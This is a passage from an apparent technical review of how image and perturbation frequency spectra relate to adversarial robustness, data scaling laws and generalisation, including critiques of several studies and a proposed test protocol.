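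The spectrum of adversarial perturbations depends on the network as well as the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* found that perturbations against a network biased towards low frequencies were more concentrated at low frequencies. This agrees with the difference Yin and colleagues found between ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the same images.

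### Robust networks and low frequencies

Many kinds of robust network rely more on low frequencies than ordinary networks do. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) first studied networks trained to imitate brains. They trained a ResNet-18 both to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images and to make its internal outputs for different images as similar to each other as the responses in a mouse's visual cortex were. They also trained a VGG19 on greyscale TinyImageNet images while training it to predict responses in a monkey's visual cortex.

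For each network, the half-power frequency was calculated for the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label. Half of the perturbation's energy lies below this frequency. A perfectly even spectrum would have a half-power frequency of about 0.40 cycles per pixel.

| Network | Average smallest perturbation | Half-power frequency (cycles per pixel) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.34/255 | 0.442 |
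| The same with mouse data | 3.09/255 | 0.316 |
| VGG19, TinyImageNet | 1.93/255 | 0.316 |
| The same with monkey data | 2.64/255 | 0.306 |

The mouse data more than doubled the perturbation needed and clearly shifted it towards low frequencies. The monkey data increased the perturbation needed by more than a third but hardly changed its half-power frequency. Robustness can therefore improve considerably without much change in the spectrum. The two ordinary networks also fit the dataset pattern, since their perturbations were more high-frequency than an even spectrum on CIFAR-10 and less so on TinyImageNet.

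Li and colleagues tested which frequencies the networks rely on with hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. They raised the cutoff frequency between the two pictures until the network was equally likely to assign either label. This cutoff was about 8.4 cycles across the image for the ordinary ResNet-18 and about 5.9 for the one trained with mouse data. The second network therefore needed less of the low-frequency picture to recognise it. This result supports the perturbation spectra, and the test doesn't use any attack.

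They then compared 17 networks trained on colour CIFAR-10 images, including seven with adversarial training and two trained to resist corruptions. Every robust network had a lower half-power frequency than the ordinary ones, and networks that took larger perturbations to fool tended to have lower half-power frequencies. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) reports that the units of robust networks have preferred frequencies closer to those of neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex.

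These correlations do not show that relying on low frequencies makes a network robust, because robust training can itself cause a shift to low frequencies. In the example with two coefficients, any training method that makes the network harder to fool has to reduce its use of the weak cue at frequency 8.

Li and colleagues also tried to cause the shift directly by placing a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18. They report that the blur helped against both adversarial perturbations and corruptions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the blur both makes the network learn from low frequencies and weakens any high-frequency perturbation before it reaches the network.

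### Neurally guided networks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, separated frequency reliance from robustness more carefully. They began with neurally guided ResNet-18 networks from their earlier work, which learned to classify images from 50 ImageNet classes while their second-to-last layer learned to match human brain activity recorded with fMRI. Each network matched one of seven regions along the ventral visual stream, the pathway people use to recognise objects. Networks guided by later regions were more robust. Guidance by random signals, or by responses to the wrong images, did not bring the same gains.

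Shao and colleagues measured the perturbation spectra of these seven networks and three controls, relative to a network without guidance. They then compared the change in each octave with the gain in robustness. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the ten networks were in the same order by both measures.

| Cycles across the image | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
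| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The band from 28 to 56 cycles is the human channel that Subramanian and colleagues had identified using noise masking. Its correlation with robustness is almost perfect, but it is based on only ten networks, and any property that changes steadily from earlier to later brain regions would also correlate strongly.

The researchers therefore trained new networks to rely on chosen bands. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions that kept the original phases in one band and had scrambled phases elsewhere. If $\phi$ is the original phase at some frequency, $\phi_r$ a random phase and $M$ a number between 0 and 1, the new phase is

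$$\phi' = \text{angle of } \left( M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\, e^{i\phi_r} \right).$$

The phase stays the same where $M = 1$ and is random where $M = 0$. The amplitudes do not change, so the altered images keep their original power spectra. The network has to learn the labels of these images mainly from structure in the chosen band.

One version preserved the human channel, and another preserved only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. Two more used masks based on the blurs of earlier studies. In a 224-pixel image, a Gaussian blur with a width of 1.5 pixels keeps 99% of a wave's amplitude at 3.5 cycles per image, 50% at 28 cycles and 6% at 56. This helps explain why the earlier evidence was ambiguous, since a benefit from blurring could have come from the human channel instead of the lowest frequencies.

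Shao and colleagues trained five networks for each condition and measured their accuracy under PGD with seven perturbation limits, from 1/255 to 7/255. The training shifted the perturbation spectra towards the intended bands. But networks biased towards the human channel were less robust than ordinary ones, and the drop was larger when half of the training images were altered. Networks biased towards both the human channel and the lowest frequencies were also less robust, although this combination most closely matched the pattern in the guided networks.

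A bias towards low frequencies alone improved robustness slightly at best. The results section describes the biased network's robustness as comparable to or slightly better than the ordinary network's, but the methods section describes all the biased networks as comparable or worse.

In a separate comparison, with training matched to that of the guided networks, a shift towards low frequencies was only weakly linked to robustness. The network biased towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles had about twice as large a shift as the guided networks but was not more robust than any of them. A network trained with a mixture of blur masks had a shift up to four times as large, but was only as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital region, which had hardly shifted at all.

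The researchers scrambled one frequency band at a time to test whether networks need it. Robustness fell when they scrambled the human channel, and fell further when they scrambled frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Low frequencies therefore contribute to robustness, but relying on them more is not enough to reproduce the benefit of neural guidance.

The experiment's robustness score combines accuracy under attacks of different sizes, so it also falls if the altered images make a network less accurate in general. This could hide a small benefit of the frequency bias. Comparing networks with equal accuracy on unperturbed images would remove the problem. This change is unlikely to alter the main result, because the guided networks gained robustness with much smaller spectral shifts.

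Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness comes from how a network arranges images internally, for example by keeping images of one class close together and easy to separate from others. A preference for certain frequencies would then be a by-product. The biased networks' internal arrangements were generally no more similar to the brain's than ordinary networks' were, which fits this explanation but does not test it directly.

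### Diffusion-based classifiers

A similar spectrum does not guarantee similar robustness either. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers: an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and a linear classifier on the internal outputs of a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise. Perturbations against the diffusion-based classifier had relatively little high-frequency energy and resembled those against the adversarially trained network. The diffusion-based classifier resisted small perturbations better than the ordinary network but needed adversarial training to reach competitive robustness.

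The researchers rescaled each spectrum to the same range before comparing them. The comparison therefore shows how a perturbation's energy is distributed across frequencies, but not how large the perturbation must be to fool the network. Two networks can have identical rescaled spectra even if one needs a perturbation several times as large as the other does.

On ImageNet, an ordinary vision transformer depended less on high frequencies than the ordinary CIFAR-10 network did. It also depended more on middle frequencies than the other two ImageNet classifiers did. The difference between the ImageNet transformer and the CIFAR-10 network agrees with Maiya and colleagues' finding that the dataset matters, although the architectures also differ.

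Huang and colleagues then used the diffusion model's internal outputs as an extra target during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 63.4% to 64.1%. The network's sensitivity fell overall, especially at low frequencies, where it had been concentrated. When the target came from a network trained to classify noisy images, accuracy under attack fell to 62.6%, and sensitivity to middle and high frequencies rose. This drop in accuracy fits the high-frequency account. The gain with the diffusion model does not fit the idea that networks become robust by depending more on low frequencies, though a gain of less than one point is weak evidence on its own.

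## Can a dataset's spectrum predict how well a model will generalise?

A dataset's spectrum helps predict how many training images some simple models need, but only when combined with information about the labels. It is a poor guide to performance on images that differ from the training set in source, style or quality (shifted data), because models trained on the same dataset vary widely in how well they handle such images. Grouping test images by their spectra can reveal groups on which a model does unusually badly, but someone still has to check which groups those are.

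### How much data a task needs

Theories of learning use the eigenvalue spectrum of a dataset's covariance matrix. Each entry in this matrix is the average product of two pixels' deviations from their means. The eigenvectors are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the images along one component. If every position in an image has the same statistics, as is roughly true of photographs, the components are Fourier waves, and the eigenvalues are the average power spectrum sorted from strongest to weakest.

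The clearest results concern kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new image from the labels of similar training images. Kernel regression is equivalent to a linear model on a long list of features computed from each image. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression under some conditions, so theorists use it as a simplified model of them.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, show how the spectrum can set a scaling law, a formula for how the test loss falls as the training set grows. Let $\lambda_i$ be the $i$-th largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, and $L(D)$ the test loss after training on $D$ images. Then

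$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{i^{\,1+\alpha}} \quad\text{implies}\quad L(D) \propto D^{-\alpha}.$$

Roughly speaking, $D$ images are enough to learn the $D$ strongest components, and the remaining loss is the sum of the later eigenvalues, about $D^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. Doubling the data therefore halves the loss if $\alpha$ is 1, but reduces it by only 20% if $\alpha$ is 0.33.

For a linear model on raw pixels, the features are the pixels. About $\pi f^2$ waves have a frequency below $f$, so if power falls as $1/f^p$, the $i$-th largest eigenvalue falls as $1/i^{p/2}$, and $\alpha = p/2 - 1$. Pirovano's exponent of 2.66 for CIFAR-10 gives $\alpha = 0.33$, while an exponent of 2 gives $\alpha = 0$, where the loss no longer falls as a power of the amount of data. Under this rule, modest differences between spectra imply large differences in how much extra data helps, at least while there are fewer images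 than pixels.

Bahri and colleagues tested the rule on shrunken MNIST digits, using features from fully connected networks with random weights. The exponents of the loss matched those of the spectra. However, they generated the labels with a random function that treated all the features alike, whereas real labels may depend mostly on the strong components or mostly on the weak ones. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) therefore uses a separate exponent for the labels. The loss then depends on both exponents, unless the labels depend so heavily on the strong components that the spectrum alone limits how fast the loss falls.

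How well a model generalises depends on the labels as well as the images. For example, shuffling the labels of CIFAR-10 leaves the covariance matrix of the images unchanged, but no model's expected test accuracy can then exceed 10%. Correct labels can also depend on structure that the covariance matrix does not capture, as in the earlier example of two separable classes with identical second moments.

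Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, measured the labels as well as the images. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance of the images along principal component $i$, and $z_i$ an image's position along it, rescaled to a variance of 1. They write the labels as a sum of polynomials such as $z_1$, $z_1z_2$ and $z_2^2-1$, and estimate the eigenvalue of each polynomial as

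$$\lambda = c_{\ell} \prod_i \gamma_i^{a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the power of $z_i$ in the leading term, $\ell$ is the sum of these powers, and $c_\ell$ depends on the kernel and the overall size of the data. Kernel regression needs fewer images to learn a polynomial with a larger eigenvalue. If $\gamma_1 = 1$ and $\gamma_2 = 1/4$, the eigenvalues of $z_2$, $z_1z_2$ and $z_2^2-1$ are $c_1/4$, $c_2/4$ and $c_2/16$. A task that depends on the square of a weak component therefore needs far more data than one that depends on a strong component directly.

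They used these two measurements to predict how the test error of kernel regression falls with the number of training images. The predictions agreed well with experiments on SVHN, ImageNet and CIFAR-5m (millions of generated images resembling CIFAR-10), for both real two-class tasks and artificial ones. The formula assumes that the data roughly follow bell curves, and it worked better for CIFAR images than for the simpler images of SVHN and MNIST. It also fails when the kernel is so narrow that only nearly identical images count as similar.

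The formula partly extends to neural networks. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer fully connected networks to reproduce single polynomials, and the training time was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. But these networks, like the kernels, have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would leave the predicted learning curve unchanged, but would make the images much harder for a convolutional network to learn. A measure of difficulty that suits one kind of model may therefore not apply to another.

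Real networks also change their features during training, so the features need not inherit the spectrum of the images. In random-feature models, which keep their features fixed, the features' spectrum has almost the same power-law exponent as the input's. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) notes that the learning algorithm, the complexity of the target and feature learning also shape scaling laws. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) cites a similar finding, that responses in the mouse visual cortex keep a power-law spectrum even when experimenters flatten the spectrum of the images.

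Bahri and colleagues' experiments with a 28-layer convolutional network suggest that the images still matter a great deal. Merging CIFAR-100 classes into broader categories changed the network's performance but not its scaling exponent, whereas adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed the exponent considerably. The researchers suggest that networks may largely learn the structure of the images, whatever the task. But the noise also hides details that identify the objects, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the spectrum.

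### Performance on shifted data

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The networks differed in their training, which included various augmentations, adversarial training and newer training recipes. Their average accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 29% to 60%. The original dataset was the same for all of them, so its spectrum cannot explain this range. A diagnostic might predict generalisation better if it also described the augmented images each network received.

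They measured the trained networks' frequency biases instead. To calculate a network's low-frequency bias, they divided its accuracy on low-pass images by its accuracy on unfiltered images, and averaged this ratio over cutoffs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the frequency range. They defined high-frequency bias in the same way with high-pass filters. They then calculated rank correlations between these biases and accuracy on ordinary images, corrupted or unusually difficult ones, artworks and sketches, and images perturbed by a weak PGD attack.

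Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias had a meaningful correlation only with accuracy under attack. A few of the networks show how opposite trends can cancel out. In this table, ImageNet-R consists of renditions such as cartoons and toys, and DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through altered neural networks:

| Training | Low-frequency bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | PGD |
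|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (compares altered copies of images) | 0.44 | 75.3% | 39.6% | 30.2% | 13.3% |
| Ordinary | 0.63 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 18.4% |
| AugMix | 0.74 | 77.5% | 50.8% | 41.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.84 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 46.8% | 40.4% |
| Adversarial, limit 1/255 | 0.74 | 72.0% | 38.8% | 41.0% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 0.78 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 52.6% |

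Among the networks without adversarial training, those with a stronger low-frequency bias are more accurate on corrupted images, but of the two adversarially trained networks, the one with the stronger bias is less accurate. The AugMix network and the adversarially trained network with the smaller perturbation limit have the same bias, 0.74, yet the AugMix network is 12 points more accurate on ImageNet-C and 35 points less accurate under attack. Even a correct measurement of low-frequency bias would therefore be of little use to someone who didn't know how the network was trained.

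High-frequency bias correlated moderately to strongly with every kind of accuracy, and the correlation was positive for all of them except accuracy under attack. Much of the positive correlation reflects the difference between networks that recognise almost nothing in high-pass images and networks that recognise a little. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the gains levelled off or reversed beyond that, and that even the strongest network recognised only about 9% of the high-pass images. They warn that frequency shortcuts could explain the benefit, although the same shortcuts are unlikely to help on so many different test sets.

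They also repeated Subramanian and colleagues' noise-masking test, using all 50,000 validation images. Networks with narrower frequency channels were more accurate on ordinary and corrupted images but less accurate under attack. The channel's centre frequency did not correlate with any of these accuracies. The measurement was sensitive to how well each network handled low contrast. Before they corrected for this, the ordinary network's fitted channel was more than 11,000 octaves wide.

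Changing one model's frequency preference gives more direct evidence than comparing many different models. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) did this with CLIP models in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. To measure simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to represent simple functions, they gradually replaced one frequency band of an image with the same band from another image and recorded how much the model's output varied. They then divided the model's sensitivity to the low band by its sensitivity to the high band.

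This ratio describes input frequency, so it measures simplicity only indirectly. The linear checkerboard model described earlier is very simple, but by this ratio it would have almost no simplicity bias.

To strengthen the low-frequency bias in CLIP's ResNet-50, Chang and colleagues smoothed the function that each unit applies to its input, then trained the model further on CIFAR-10. One smoothing setting raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.39. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets for the same classes rose from 90.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy under PGD, an adversarial attack, fell from 41% to 27%, although Gavrikov and Keuper's networks tended to be more accurate under attack when they had a stronger low-frequency bias.

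The best setting also depended on the dataset. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, both ResNets tested had their highest average scores with less smoothing. But for the ResNet-50, the whole gain came from images like those in training, where the score rose from 42.5 to 46.2, while on the shifted images it fell slightly, from 27.4 to 27.0. Chang and colleagues suggest that iWildCam needs more high-frequency detail because its images are larger and more intricate. They formed this explanation after seeing the scores, so it still needs testing on other datasets. They also acknowledge that models with different simplicity biases can perform equally well.

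### Which images a model gets wrong

A spectrum may be more useful for finding unusual images within a test set. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, trained networks to detect collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), lung consolidation and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) in chest X-rays. The training images came from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. The test images came from CheXpert and three other collections, MIMIC, NIH and PadChest.

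For each X-ray, they averaged the sizes of the Fourier coefficients at each distance from the centre of the spectrum, which gives a short profile of amplitude against frequency, without direction or phase. They compared profiles by correlation, which ignores overall contrast, and sorted the images into 2 to 10 clusters. They then measured the network's AUROC in each cluster. The AUROC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than one without it, and guessing would give 0.5.

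The AUROC varied more between spectral clusters than between random groups, in some cases nearly twice as much. This held even when the random groups matched the clusters in size and share of positive images, and it held for three network architectures. But the clustering pooled all four collections, and the network's performance differed between them. For atelectasis, the AUROC was 0.89 on PadChest and 0.74 on MIMIC. If the clusters partly separated images by hospital, that alone would make the AUROC vary widely between them. Comparing the clusters with random groups that have the same mix of hospitals would control for this.

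A second analysis avoids the problem by treating each collection separately. It starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar ones until a distance threshold. Halimi and colleagues combined all clusters of fewer than 10 images into one outlier group. They compared its AUROC with that of the full test set, and did the same for outliers found by two existing methods, which require labels. The table summarises the differences for three conditions in three unfamiliar collections:

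| Method | Average size of the difference | Average difference | Cases with lower AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral outliers | 0.103 | −0.086 | 7 of 9 |
| Lee and colleagues (2018) | 0.077 | −0.025 | 5 of 9 |
| Tardy and colleagues (2019) | 0.059 | −0.032 | 6 of 9 |

The paper reports only the average size of the differences, which also counts outlier groups that did better than the full test set. The signed average is more relevant to finding failures, and it favours the spectral method more strongly. The paper also gives an average of 0.053 for the last method, but that method's nine values average 0.059.

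For pleural effusion in the NIH images, the AUROC was 0.645 in the spectral outlier group and 0.835 overall, while groups defined by age, sex or direction of view all scored between 0.824 and 0.863. The low score is weaker evidence if the outlier group is small. With 10 positive and 10 negative images, for example, the AUROC would typically vary by about 0.09 by chance.

The method does not predict whether the network will perform better or worse on an outlier group. On PadChest, the outlier groups for atelectasis and pleural effusion had a higher AUROC than the full test set. On CheXpert, the source of the training images, the outliers did not stand out. An unusual spectrum is therefore a reason to check the network's performance on a group, but that check still requires labelled images.

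It is also unclear which property of the X-rays matters. Halimi and colleagues mention sharpness and sensor noise, which mostly affect high frequencies. But if amplitude falls as $1/f$, the three lowest frequencies account for about 86% of the variation in a profile, so they dominate the correlation unless one takes logarithms first. The clusters may mostly reflect coarse features, such as how much of the frame the patient fills. The study does not compare its method with simple pixel statistics such as brightness or contrast, which might identify the same failures.

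### Resolution and units

Gavrikov and Keuper's cutoffs are fractions of the frequency range, so they correspond to different amounts of detail at different image sizes. A cutoff of 30% keeps waves of up to 33 cycles across a 224-pixel image, but only 4 cycles across a 32-pixel image. It keeps about 9% of the coefficients, because the filter covers 30% of the range in each direction. A network could appear to need more of the spectrum on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet only because the same object occupies a larger part of the frequency range in CIFAR-10's smaller images.

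Enlarging an image creates a related problem. CLIP's usual preprocessing enlarges a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 224 pixels, but the enlarged image has no real detail above 16 cycles in either direction. Chang and colleagues' low band covers the lowest quarter of the frequency range, which extends to at least 28 cycles in a 224-pixel image. If they applied it after enlargement, it contained all the real detail in CIFAR-10, and the other bands contained only artefacts of the enlargement. CIFAR-10 would then appear to favour low frequencies regardless of what its images showed.

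Halimi and colleagues recommend cropping the X-rays rather than resizing them, because resizing alters high frequencies, but in their experiments they resized every image to a height of 224 pixels. Images with different original heights may lose different amounts of detail when resized to the same height. Reporting the original size and the cutoff in cycles per image would make such studies easier to compare. Cycles per object would be a better unit where objects vary in size.

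### A test protocol

A useful spectral diagnostic should predict results before anyone has seen them, and do so better than simpler measures. An experiment could test this in four steps:

1. Choose the diagnostic, its units and its frequency range, and write down the prediction before training any model.
2. Make several versions of one dataset with different spectra but the same labels, and check that people recognise the objects equally well in all of them.
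3. Train several architectures on each version, starting each from several random seeds and using more than one training method.
4. Make the same prediction from simple pixel statistics, and compare the two on results that played no part in choosing either.

Bahri and colleagues' rule can supply the prediction for the first step. One could change the power-law exponent of CIFAR-10 images while preserving their phases, as Pirovano did, and give all versions the same contrast. For exponents of 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0, the raw-pixel version of the rule gives an $\alpha$ of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A tenfold increase in training data should reduce the loss to 79%, 50% and 32% of its previous value. Neural networks may not match these numbers, but if the rule extends to them, extra data should help most on the version with the steepest spectrum.

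The check on recognisability matters because a steep spectrum blurs the picture and a shallow one makes it grainy. If people also find one version harder to recognise, a model's lower accuracy on it may reflect lost information about the objects. The experiment also needs a control that keeps the spectrum and changes something else, such as a small part of the phases. Yin and colleagues' fog noise matched the average spectrum of fog but did not prepare a network for fog, so matching the spectrum does not guarantee the same effect.

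Training with several seeds shows how much accuracy varies by chance, and using several training methods tests whether the prediction holds beyond one kind of network. The results should be reported separately for each class and training method, because opposite trends can cancel in an average, as they did for low-frequency bias.

Suitable pixel statistics include mean brightness, contrast and the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels. The power spectrum determines the last two, so if they predict accuracy as well as the full spectrum does, the spectrum's finer details don't improve the prediction. For the X-rays, researchers could use labelled images from some hospitals to find which kinds of spectrum go with poor accuracy. They could then select images with these kinds of spectrum from a new hospital, before checking any labels there, and compare the network's errors on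 them with its errors on an equally large group selected by brightness and contrast.
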